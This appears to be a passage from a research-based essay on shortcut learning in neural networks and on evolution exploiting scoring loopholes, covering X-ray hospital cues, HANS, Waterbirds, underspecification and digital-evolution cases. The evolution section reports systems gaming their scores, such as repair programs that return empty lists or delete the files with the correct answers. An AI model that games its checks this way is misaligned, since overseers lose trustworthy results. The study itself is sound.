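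To test this directly, Zech and colleagues made five training sets that differed only in how strongly pneumonia correlated with the hospital a patient came from. Each set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5 per cent of all patients had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Score on new images from both | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
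| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an image came from did not help predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on images from the two training hospitals and on those from Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the training hospitals, but it did not improve on those from Indiana. Its performance there seemed to decline, but this is less certain because the Indiana collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

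The researchers also separately trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Pneumonia was much harder to detect, and training on the balanced set gave a score of only 0.739.

One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the images also revealed the hospital. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. The cause may be differences in how hospitals take, process or compress their images. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The researchers later learned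 that the two used machines from different manufacturers.

Later work on COVID-19 found a similar problem. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) report high accuracy on X-rays from sources in the training data but poor accuracy on X-rays from new sources. They attribute this to features such as differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning.

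A metal token is a cue that a radiologist can see and knows to ignore, not something hidden in a remote part of the space of possible solutions. The network had only the labels to learn from, and these correlated with the token in the training data.

### Shared words in place of meaning

Word overlap is a similar easy cue in text. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise guarantees the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The usual training set, MNLI, has 392,702 sentence pairs that paid workers helped write. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models scored well on MNLI by checking whether the two sentences shared words.

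They built a test called HANS around three rules that often work but are not valid:

- The premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- The premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- The premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

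HANS has 30,000 pairs, and the rules give the wrong answer for half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a Google language model already trained on a large amount of text. BERT got 84 per cent right on MNLI. On HANS, all four models answered "entailment" almost every time, so they were nearly perfect on the half where the rules work and mostly scored below 10 per cent on the other half, where guessing would give 50 per cent. BERT was wrong on every pair whose hypothesis swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

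People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Ninety-five online workers averaged 76 per cent and three linguists averaged 97 per cent. But the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75 per cent) or not (77 per cent), so the shared-word rule can't explain their mistakes.

A model trained on MNLI gains little by learning anything better than word overlap. Among the training pairs where the first rule applies, 2,158 support it and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89 per cent of the time. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A second simple rule, that a missing negation means contradiction, handles those. That leaves 128 pairs in the whole training set from which a model could learn how word order affects meaning. Under the two-part code described earlier, a long rule that corrects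 so few errors adds more length than it saves.

BERT probably already had the grammatical information it needed, since McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did well on tasks that require telling subjects from objects. When they added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, most of the failures disappeared.

Some of the replacement rules were shortcuts too. In one experiment, the researchers left out passive sentences that entail the hypothesis but kept those that don't. BERT then got every entailing passive wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "no entailment". As the easy-path explanation predicts, removing one easy rule can lead a network to learn the next easiest one.

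BERT still fails in this way when trained on MNLI alone. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training scores 84.6 per cent on MNLI, but 9.5 per cent on the HANS pairs where all the words match and the answer is not entailment.

### What newer language models score

Large language models usually answer such questions from a written prompt, without further training on MNLI. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested several of them on parts of HANS. On pairs where the rules fail, GPT-4 got 100 per cent right for shared words, 73.5 per cent for unbroken stretches and 80.0 per cent for complete clauses. LLaMA2-Chat-13B, a smaller model from Meta, got 42.2, 6.0 and 0.8 per cent, although it got at least 95.9 per cent right where the rules work. On shared words, Mistral-7B did better where the rule fails (96.2 per cent) than where it works (53.9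 per cent), so its errors need an explanation other than reliance on the rule.

In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 82 per cent on all of HANS and 91 per cent on MNLI. A version of BERT trained on MNLI scored 52 per cent on HANS and 84 per cent on MNLI. The gap between the two tests was 32 percentage points for BERT and 9 for GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and some HANS sentences may have been in their training text, because HANS has been public since 2019.

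Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested newer models in another way. They deleted every noun from the sentence pairs, which often makes the question impossible for a person, and measured how much of the performance remained:

share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy with nouns − chance)

They compared MNLI with ANLI, a successor whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer easy cues. Researchers had trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the task. The other models in the table answered from a prompt.

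| Model | MNLI, accuracy (%) | ANLI, accuracy (%) | MNLI, share kept (%) | ANLI, share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 56.1 | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 70 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 49 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 | 43 | 38 |

Most of the models kept at least twice as much of their performance on MNLI as on ANLI. The exception was Grok 4.7, the only one that reasoned before answering, but the researchers tested it on just 400 questions from each task.

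To check whether the models had memorised MNLI from their training text, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of the OLMo family for passages from MNLI and ANLI. They found the premises of 72 per cent of the questions in the first round of ANLI but only 21 per cent of those in MNLI, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Removing nouns also hurt performance at least as much on questions whose premises were probably in the models' training data as on the rest.

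They then wrote new questions based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Some questions imitated the style of MNLI, and others avoided its known cues, such as negation in contradictions. All eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style questions. When the researchers left only nouns and verbs, removing the small grammatical words that carry such cues, the models kept more of their performance on the other questions.

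These results show that the cues in MNLI are still enough for current models to guess many answers, but not that the models ignore nouns when nouns are present. A model may use the meaning of the full sentence when it is intact and rely on the remaining cues only when the other words have been deleted. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that this kind of robustness reveals more about the benchmark than about the model.

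### Patterns that people cannot see

People can recognise fur, metal tokens and shared words once someone points them out, but some of the patterns that image classifiers use are much harder to notice. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. For example, a network may label a picture of a dog as a cat after changes that a person can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these changes affect real patterns in the data, which are "highly predictive, yet brittle" and which people can't make sense of. Many researchers had taken the wrong answers for a malfunction.

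Their main experiment turned the altered pictures into training data:

1. They altered each picture so that a trained network gave it a chosen wrong label.
2. They stored the picture with that wrong label, so a picture that still looked like a dog now counted as a cat.
3. They trained a new network on these pictures only.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered pictures with correct labels.

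The training set would look mislabeled to a person, but the new network did well on ordinary pictures, according to the summary in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). The alterations must have contained something that also indicates a cat in real photographs. In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile patterns from the training pictures. Networks trained on the result were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures, so the patterns had improved accuracy.

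The first experiment had two versions. In one, the wrong labels were random, so the visible animal didn't help predict them. In the other, the label depended on the original class, so a network could also have learned a rule such as "whatever looks like a dog is a cat". *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that networks learned the fragile patterns even in the second version. In the first experiment of Shah and colleagues, by contrast, networks used one feature and ignored all the others.

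### Simple, far-fetched or merely invisible?

A pattern can be invisible to people and still be very simple for a network. Suppose a picture has 40,000 pixels, each with random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In pictures of cats, a fixed pattern also makes each pixel 0.01 brighter or darker, and in pictures of dogs the pattern is reversed. Guessing the animal from a single pixel would be right only 50.4 per cent of the time, and nobody could see the pattern through the noise.

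A simple rule is to add up all the pixels, flipping the sign of those where the cat pattern is darker, and answer "cat" if the total is above zero. For cats, the total averages 40,000 × 0.01 = 400. The noise partly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of √40,000 = 200, so the total is above zero for 97.7 per cent of cats and below zero for the same share of dogs. If someone shifts every pixel by 0.02 against the pattern, the average for cats becomes −400 and the rule gets 97.7 per cent of them wrong.

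This rule needs only one straight cut, so by Shah and colleagues' measure it is as simple as a rule can be. It is also accurate, fragile and invisible. Shah and colleagues' rotated data showed that a feature can be spread across many inputs without being hard to learn. This example is simpler than real photographs, but it shows that invisibility is not evidence of a complicated rule or a wide search.

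Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can learn the fragile patterns and that these patterns are useful, but not that they are the easiest ones available. To compare them with visible shapes, someone would have to measure separately how hard each is to learn, as Marty and colleagues did with colours and digits.

Wide exploration fits part of the result, because no designer would have thought of using these features. But the networks found them by ordinary gradient descent, and nothing in the experiments links the patterns to how many possibilities the networks tried. The most direct explanation for the strangeness is that a network receives a list of numbers, and nothing makes it favor the differences that people notice. That is consistent with both simplicity bias and wide exploration.

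People may be able to detect some of the patterns that networks respond to in adversarial images, even if they would never use those patterns to name the object. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer had given each one. Their guesses were well above chance for most of the images.

Another reply, Preetum Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), argues that some adversarial examples are malfunctions. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* likewise separates changes that add or remove predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Such a bug is an error on inputs for which the training data did not determine the answer, not a cue that the network learned because it was easy or a clever solution that people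 overlooked.

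## Does the strangeness go away when the easy cue is blocked?

Blocking the easy cue usually brings a network closer to the intended solution, but the network rarely reaches it. Researchers have tried changing the training images, retraining only the last layer, forcing several models to differ, and changing the activation function. Each experiment tests the easy-path explanation, which predicts that the network will switch to the intended rule or to the next easiest one.

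### Painting over the texture

Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A picture of a lemur kept the animal's outline but lost the texture of its fur, so texture no longer predicted the label.

To check that repainting had blocked the easy cue, they used the networks that see only small patches. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, these networks had the right label among their first five guesses for 70.0 per cent of ordinary pictures but only 10.0 per cent of repainted ones. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0 per cent on the repainted pictures, so those pictures still contained enough information for the task.

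On the cue-conflict test, the share of answers that followed the outline rose from 22 per cent to 81 per cent. The retrained network was also more accurate on pictures with most kinds of distortion, such as added noise, though not blurring. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.1 to 60.2 per cent. Part of the improvement on the cue-conflict test may also have come from training on similar pictures, because Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to make both the training and the test pictures, although with a different program for each.

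They then trained a network on ordinary and repainted pictures together and finished its training on ordinary pictures alone. It scored 76.7 per cent on ImageNet, slightly better than the standard network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, report that it followed the outline in only 20.5 per cent of cases, about the same as a standard network. The preference for texture returned once texture predicted the label again, as we would expect from the easy-path explanation. Yet the network was better than the standard one at locating objects in pictures, so it had probably kept some information about shape that it no longer used to choose labels.

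### Birds on the wrong background

Kirichenko and colleagues tested directly whether networks learn features they don't use. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the wrong kind of background. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 98.1 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest across the four combinations of bird and background, was 74.9 per cent.

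The researchers also made versions of the data with different degrees of matching, and tested the networks on birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird half the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
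| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

When the background was replaced with grey, a network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds did almost as well as one trained without backgrounds. It had learned to recognise the birds, but gave too much weight to the background when there was one.

Kirichenko and colleagues corrected those weights in three steps:

1. They trained the network as usual on the unbalanced pictures.
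2. They threw away its last layer and froze all the others.
3. They trained a new last layer on a small set of pictures in which all four combinations were equally common.

Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent but lowered average accuracy to 94.2 per cent. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group, reached 91.4 per cent but requires a background label for every training picture. On celebrity portraits, only 1 per cent of which show blond men, retraining the last layer to recognise blond hair raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent.

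The last layer only multiplies the features from the earlier layers by weights and adds up the results, so it can't detect anything new in a picture. Suppose that, for a waterbird on land, the bird features add 2 points towards "waterbird" and the background features take away 3. The total is −1, so the network gets the answer wrong. Halving the weight on the background features raises the total to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which corrects the answer. If the earlier layers had recorded nothing about the bird, no choice of weights could have done this, so the network must already have learned the harder feature.

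These networks had trained on ImageNet before training on Waterbirds, and might have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed a zero or a one, and the bottom half showed a harder digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the top half always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0 per cent on the worst group. A new last layer could still classify the bottom half well if it showed a digit or clothing, but not if it showed a vehicle. When the top half was wrong in just 1 per cent of the training pictures, the new layer could classify all three well.

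Networks can therefore fail to learn a harder feature properly, but in these tests that happened only when the easy cue never failed and the harder feature was much more difficult than the cue. In the other cases, the network had already learned the features and favored the easier one only in how much weight it gave each.

Retraining only the last layer on repainted pictures raised the share of ResNet-50's answers that followed the outline from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent, whereas training the whole network on them produced 81.4 per cent. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst-performing group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious cues.

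### Making models differ

Another approach is to push the search away from the easy solution without saying which cue to avoid. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many models at once and penalised them for responding to the same parts of the input. They compared the models' input gradients, which record how strongly a model's answer changes when each part of the input changes slightly. Training then reduced

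total = sum of the models' classification errors + λ × sum of the overlaps between pairs of input gradients

The overlap between two models is large when both respond to the same part of a picture in the same way, and λ sets the weight given to this overlap.

The researchers tested the method on collages of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, any one block was enough to predict which of two classes a collage belonged to. In each test, only one block was still informative. The table shows the accuracy of the best model on each test, in per cent, where chance is 50.

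| Models trained | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With only that block informative | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 models forced to differ | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 32 models forced to differ | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 models forced to differ | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |

Starting 32 ordinary models from different random weights widens the search by trying more candidates, but every one of them used only the digit. Shah and colleagues had also found that neither combining several networks nor training on adversarial examples removed the preference for the easy cue. The models used the other blocks only when the researchers penalised overlap between models, and even then more models relied on the easier blocks than on the photograph.

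If wide exploration explained the strangeness, the extra searching should have given stranger results, but it led to features people would also recognise. But the researchers put only four useful features into the collages, so the experiment can't show what a forced search would find in ordinary photographs.

The gains were smaller on more natural pictures. In one dataset, the training photographs show each of six activities in a typical place, such as climbing on rock, and the test photographs show it somewhere else, such as on ice. The best of 64 models improved from 64.9 to 67.1 per cent. In another dataset, models train on three styles of picture, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and are tested on a fourth. The best model improved from 82.9 to 84.2 per cent on average.

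Picking the best model also requires information that the training data do not contain. Teney and colleagues point out that the same activity photographs and labels could equally well be used to train a model to recognise places.

### Changing the activation function

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues changed the network's simplicity bias directly by using a computer to design its activation function, a curve made of about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on examples held back from training. Each round used new starting weights so that the curve would suit the task and not one particular network.

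The researchers tested this on collages of a digit and a photograph, with ten classes. A network with ReLU units relied only on the digit and did no better than chance, 10 per cent, when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then designed one activation function to favour the digit and another to favour the photograph. Networks with these functions, trained on the same ambiguous collages, relied more on the half that their function favoured.

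This is strong evidence that gradient descent does not always lead networks to rely on the digit. But the networks' accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained with no competing cue, and after enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digit. To design the curves, the researchers also needed examples that showed which half mattered.

The same method showed where a preference for simple functions helps. On four standard image datasets, the designed curves were hardly better than ReLU for classifying images. When the method started from ReLU, it produced a curve very close to GELU, which is smoother and already widely used. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers settled on such curves by trial and error, largely while working on images.

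The preference was harmful in three other kinds of task:

- **Regression.** The network had to give the class of a picture as a number on a scale instead of choosing from a list. The designed curves clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.
- **Tables of data.** On 16 datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split examples by one column at a time. Designed curves closed the gap. A small change in a table, such as from Friday to Saturday, can change the right answer abruptly, while similar pictures usually have the same label. The best level of complexity varied, and ReLU did well on some of the tables.
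- **Grokking.** On addition with a modulus of 27, networks with a designed curve learned about ten times as fast as ReLU networks. A single curve designed for 22 such tasks together raised average accuracy from 19.9 to 61.5 per cent. Some networks with designed curves later got worse on new examples as training went on, which the researchers could not explain.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

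These remedies can work only because several solutions fit the same training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind. Such models may still behave very differently in use.

One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic, which has two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease, and the number of days D for which that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still healthy, infections grow at the rate

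early growth = β − 1/D

With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 per day. Both versions fit the early case numbers equally well, but at the peak about 30 per cent of the population is infected at once in the first version and about 4.5 per cent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D that training happened to start with.

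They found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training pictures. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated pictures, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones.

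How strongly a model relies on a shortcut can also depend on the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them agreed with human judgements about equally well. They then measured whether each version treated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other jobs. The correlation between a version's results and the share of women in each job in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender much more than others.

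This complicates the easy-path explanation, because if training always led to the easiest solution, the seed would hardly matter. The seed did not matter in the four-block collages, where the digit was much easier to learn than anything else. In ordinary data, several solutions are probably about equally easy, and which one a run reaches depends on chance. This isn't wide exploration either, because each run ends at one solution, with no comparison to the others.

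More recent systems that adjust themselves after training have the same problem. Some image classifiers adapt to new conditions by changing a few weights so that their answers on unlabelled pictures become more confident. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, 2026) ran one such method five times on blurred pictures with different random seeds. Final confidence was almost the same across the runs, but accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 per cent. Adapting several copies at once, pushing them apart and combining their answers improved results by about 1 to 4 per cent over existing methods.

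### When nobody has labelled the cue

To balance the Waterbirds pictures, someone first has to know that the background is the problem and label it. Some methods avoid this during training. Just Train Twice, for example, trains one model, treats its mistakes as likely exceptions to a shortcut, and gives those examples more weight when training a second model. It reached 86.7 per cent on the worst group in Waterbirds, but its developers used labelled backgrounds to choose the settings. Kirichenko and colleagues noted in 2022 that virtually all methods did so. The practice continues, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still puts methods that use such labels only for validation in a separate category. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) calls it more realistic and more challenging to have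 no labels for the cue at any stage.

Methods that do without labels for the easy cue have come close to those that use them, at least on the standard tests. *SAGE* (2026) sorts the training pictures into clusters, generates artificial pictures to fill the sparse ones, and retrains the last layer on a balanced set. It reports worst-group accuracy of 89.5 per cent on Waterbirds, compared with the 92.9 per cent that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with labelled backgrounds. Avoiding retraining as well lowers accuracy much more. The method in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) leaves the network's weights unchanged and raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9 to only 63.8 per cent, though with a smaller network.

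Some methods use the preference for easy cues to find the shortcut. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) reports an experiment on coloured digits in which the colour matched the digit in 99.7 per cent of the training pictures. A model trained for one pass through the data mostly learned the colour, so its guesses could stand in for colour labels. Using these guesses, the researchers found a smaller network inside an ordinarily trained one. The smaller network scored 90.4 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for the full network. This is further evidence that a network can contain a better solution than the one it uses.

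The trick depends on the spurious cue being the easy one. Li, Liu and Ren (*Let Samples Speak*, 2025) argue that spurious cues in real data are often too intricate for that assumption to hold. They look instead for examples that are widely scattered in the network's internal features, and report gains of more than 20 per cent in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training. Zhao, He and colleagues (*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, 2026) add that a cue inferred from a model's behaviour may not correspond to any real-world bias.

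Data with two spurious cues are a harder test. In UrbanCars, a set of car pictures, both the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car. The table, based on results in *Sebra* (2025), shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method loses when one or both cues are misleading.

| Method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
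| Learning from Failure | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Sebra (no cue labels) | 6.5 | 7.8 | 17.3 |
| Group DRO (cue labels) | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Learning from Failure, which also gives extra weight to examples that are difficult for a first model, reduced the loss from misleading backgrounds but increased the loss from misleading objects. Just Train Twice reduced the background loss further and increased the object loss less. The easy-path explanation predicts this kind of switch to the next easy cue, although the margins of error for the object loss are wide.

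Most of these figures come from the people who proposed the methods. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods under conditions closer to those in medicine, with little data and a very strong spurious cue that was also present in the validation set. Four of the methods needed labels for the cue. An automatic labelling tool had trouble with complex features and very rare exceptions, and the validation sets held too few exceptions to choose settings reliably. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, did not need the labels and was the most consistent. It changes a picture just enough to reverse the network's answer, which can reveal what the answer depended on, and adds the changed pictures to the training data.

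Training cannot give more weight to exceptions if the data contain none. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tested this by removing all examples of one group from a set of coloured digits. Methods that reweight or blend the available examples failed, and the best method reached only 59.6 per cent on the worst group.

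## Does evolution search widely, or does it also take the easy route?

Evolution often takes the easy route too. Random mutation produces some forms far more often than others, and selection can only favour a form that has already appeared. Evolution can still reach rare and complicated forms if it has enough time, or if each small step towards them increases fitness.

Many of the best-known examples come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Its organisers, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, asked researchers on specialist mailing lists for stories of surprising results and chose 32 of the 90 they received. They attribute some surprises to wide exploration, citing evolution's "creative freedom from human preconceptions" about what a solution should look like. They also give the easy-path explanation, that it is "often functionally simpler for evolution to exploit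 loopholes" in a score than to do what the experimenter wanted.

### Falling over, empty lists and alternate meals

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small networks that controlled their joints, in a simulated world with gravity and friction. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some somersaulted to travel further.

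Falling over was easy to evolve because any mutation that added height raised the score at once. When a rigid tower of height h tips over, its centre lands about h/2 to one side, so its average speed over ten seconds is about h/20. A tower twice as tall therefore scores twice as much. Walking was harder to evolve because a creature gets nowhere until several parts push in the right order.

GenProg, a program that uses evolution to repair other programs, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. The version it evolved always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. A correct sorting program would have scored the same, but the empty list was probably easier to reach.

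Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve networks that learn during their lifetime which objects are food and which are poison. They changed which objects were poisonous in every generation so that the networks could not inherit the answers. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored the objects. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could eat and refuse in turn by reversing its last reward signal. The order of the objects was a spurious cue, like the grass an image classifier might use to recognize a cow. Using it may have scored better than real learning, since a learner has to try an unfamiliar object to find out whether it is poisonous.

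The easy-path explanation fits all three cases because each trick seems to need a simpler mechanism than the intended solution. But the experimenters inferred this after seeing the results and did not measure beforehand how easy each solution was to reach.

### When the strange solution scores best

How easy a solution is to reach matters less when the score itself favours an absurd one. William Punch worked with physicists who were looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages called buckyballs. They used an evolutionary algorithm that scored each arrangement with the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms on a single point, which is physically impossible but had very low energy in the model. This arrangement is about as simple as possible, since one position describes it, but a thorough search of all arrangements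 might have found it too.

Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as designs that an earlier, non-evolutionary program had identified as probably optimal. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. Wide search fits this case better than the easy route, because the search included designs that an optical engineer would have dismissed immediately, and nothing in the account suggests that the thick lens was especially easy to reach. But the engineer's preconception would have been useful here, because it included knowledge that nobody had written into the specification.

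### Closing the loopholes

Many of the experimenters closed the loophole and ran evolution again. The table shows what happened in five cases.

| First solution | Change | Next solution |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures scored for jumping stood still as tall towers | Score the height reached by the block that started lowest | Creatures with a heavy head on a long pole fell over and flipped their foot into the air |
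| Robots in a video game wiggled up walls | Fix a bug in the game engine | Robots walked around the walls |
| GenProg's programs returned empty lists, deleted the files with the right answers or slept forever | Change the score or ban the behaviour | Programs worked properly |
| Digital organisms stopped copying themselves in a test meant to remove fast copiers | Vary the test inputs | Organisms used their speed-ups only some of the time, so some passed the test |
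| Carbon atoms all sat on one point | Forbid this in the model | Atoms formed arrangements that broke another physical law |

Each time, either the intended behaviour or another trick replaced the first solution, as the easy-path explanation predicts. Image classifiers behaved similarly when researchers blocked an easy cue. However, each change also removed the high score that the trick had earned, so the results can't show whether a trick succeeded because it was easy to reach or because nothing else scored better.

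Like the accounts that Dharna and colleagues gathered, this "greatest hits" collection can't show how common such tricks are. It may also make simple exploits seem more common than they are, because researchers were probably more likely to submit a neat trick they could explain than a design nobody understood. The organisers believe, from experience rather than a count, that a badly chosen score is the most common source of surprise.

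### Surprises without a loophole

Some of the evolved solutions did what the experimenters had asked. Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected the best ones to take one step too many and lose a few points. In one run, an organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. The counter was more elaborate than the expected solution, so the easy-path explanation doesn't fit well. But a fixed count would presumably fail on a trail of another length, so the counter was probably fragile even though it wasn't easy, like the memorised watermarks in the experiment of Marty and colleagues.

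The clearest case of wide exploration involves a six-legged robot. Cully and colleagues wanted a large stock of gaits it could fall back on if damaged. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, grouped gaits by how long each foot spent on the ground and searched for the fastest in every group. The researchers assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground the whole time, but MAP-Elites searched that group too and found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Novelty search takes this idea further by selecting for difference instead of progress towards a goal.

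Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots with two wheels and two light sensors to drive towards a light. A well-known textbook design connects each sensor to the opposite wheel, so that the robot keeps turning towards the light. Many of the evolved robots instead spun towards it in loops. Watson and Ficici found that a large share of the possible connection strengths produces spinning, while the textbook design requires a delicate balance and occupies a tiny share. A random change was therefore far more likely to produce a spinning robot than the textbook design.

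The spinning robots also coped better with higher motor speeds and differences in hardware, and they got stuck in corners less often. Spinning surprised people who knew the textbook approach, but it was easy to find.

### Many genotypes, few forms

Biologists call the inherited instructions a genotype and the form they produce a phenotype. Many genotypes can produce the same form. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, define the frequency of a form as

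frequency = number of genotypes that produce the form / total number of genotypes

In most of the systems researchers have studied, most genotypes produce one of a small minority of forms, so random mutation tends to sample those forms more often than others.

Biomorphs, branching figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins invented for his book *The Blind Watchmaker*, show how this happens. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, analysed all 46,118,408 biomorph genotypes within a limited range of gene values. Each genotype has nine whole-number genes. The first eight can take seven values each and set the directions and lengths of the lines. The ninth sets the number of rounds of branching, from one to eight. The numbers in this table follow from the drawing rules.

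| Rounds of branching | Lines drawn, at most | How many of the first eight genes matter | Genotypes that give the same drawing, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 823,543 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 16,807 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 343 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 | 8 | 1 |

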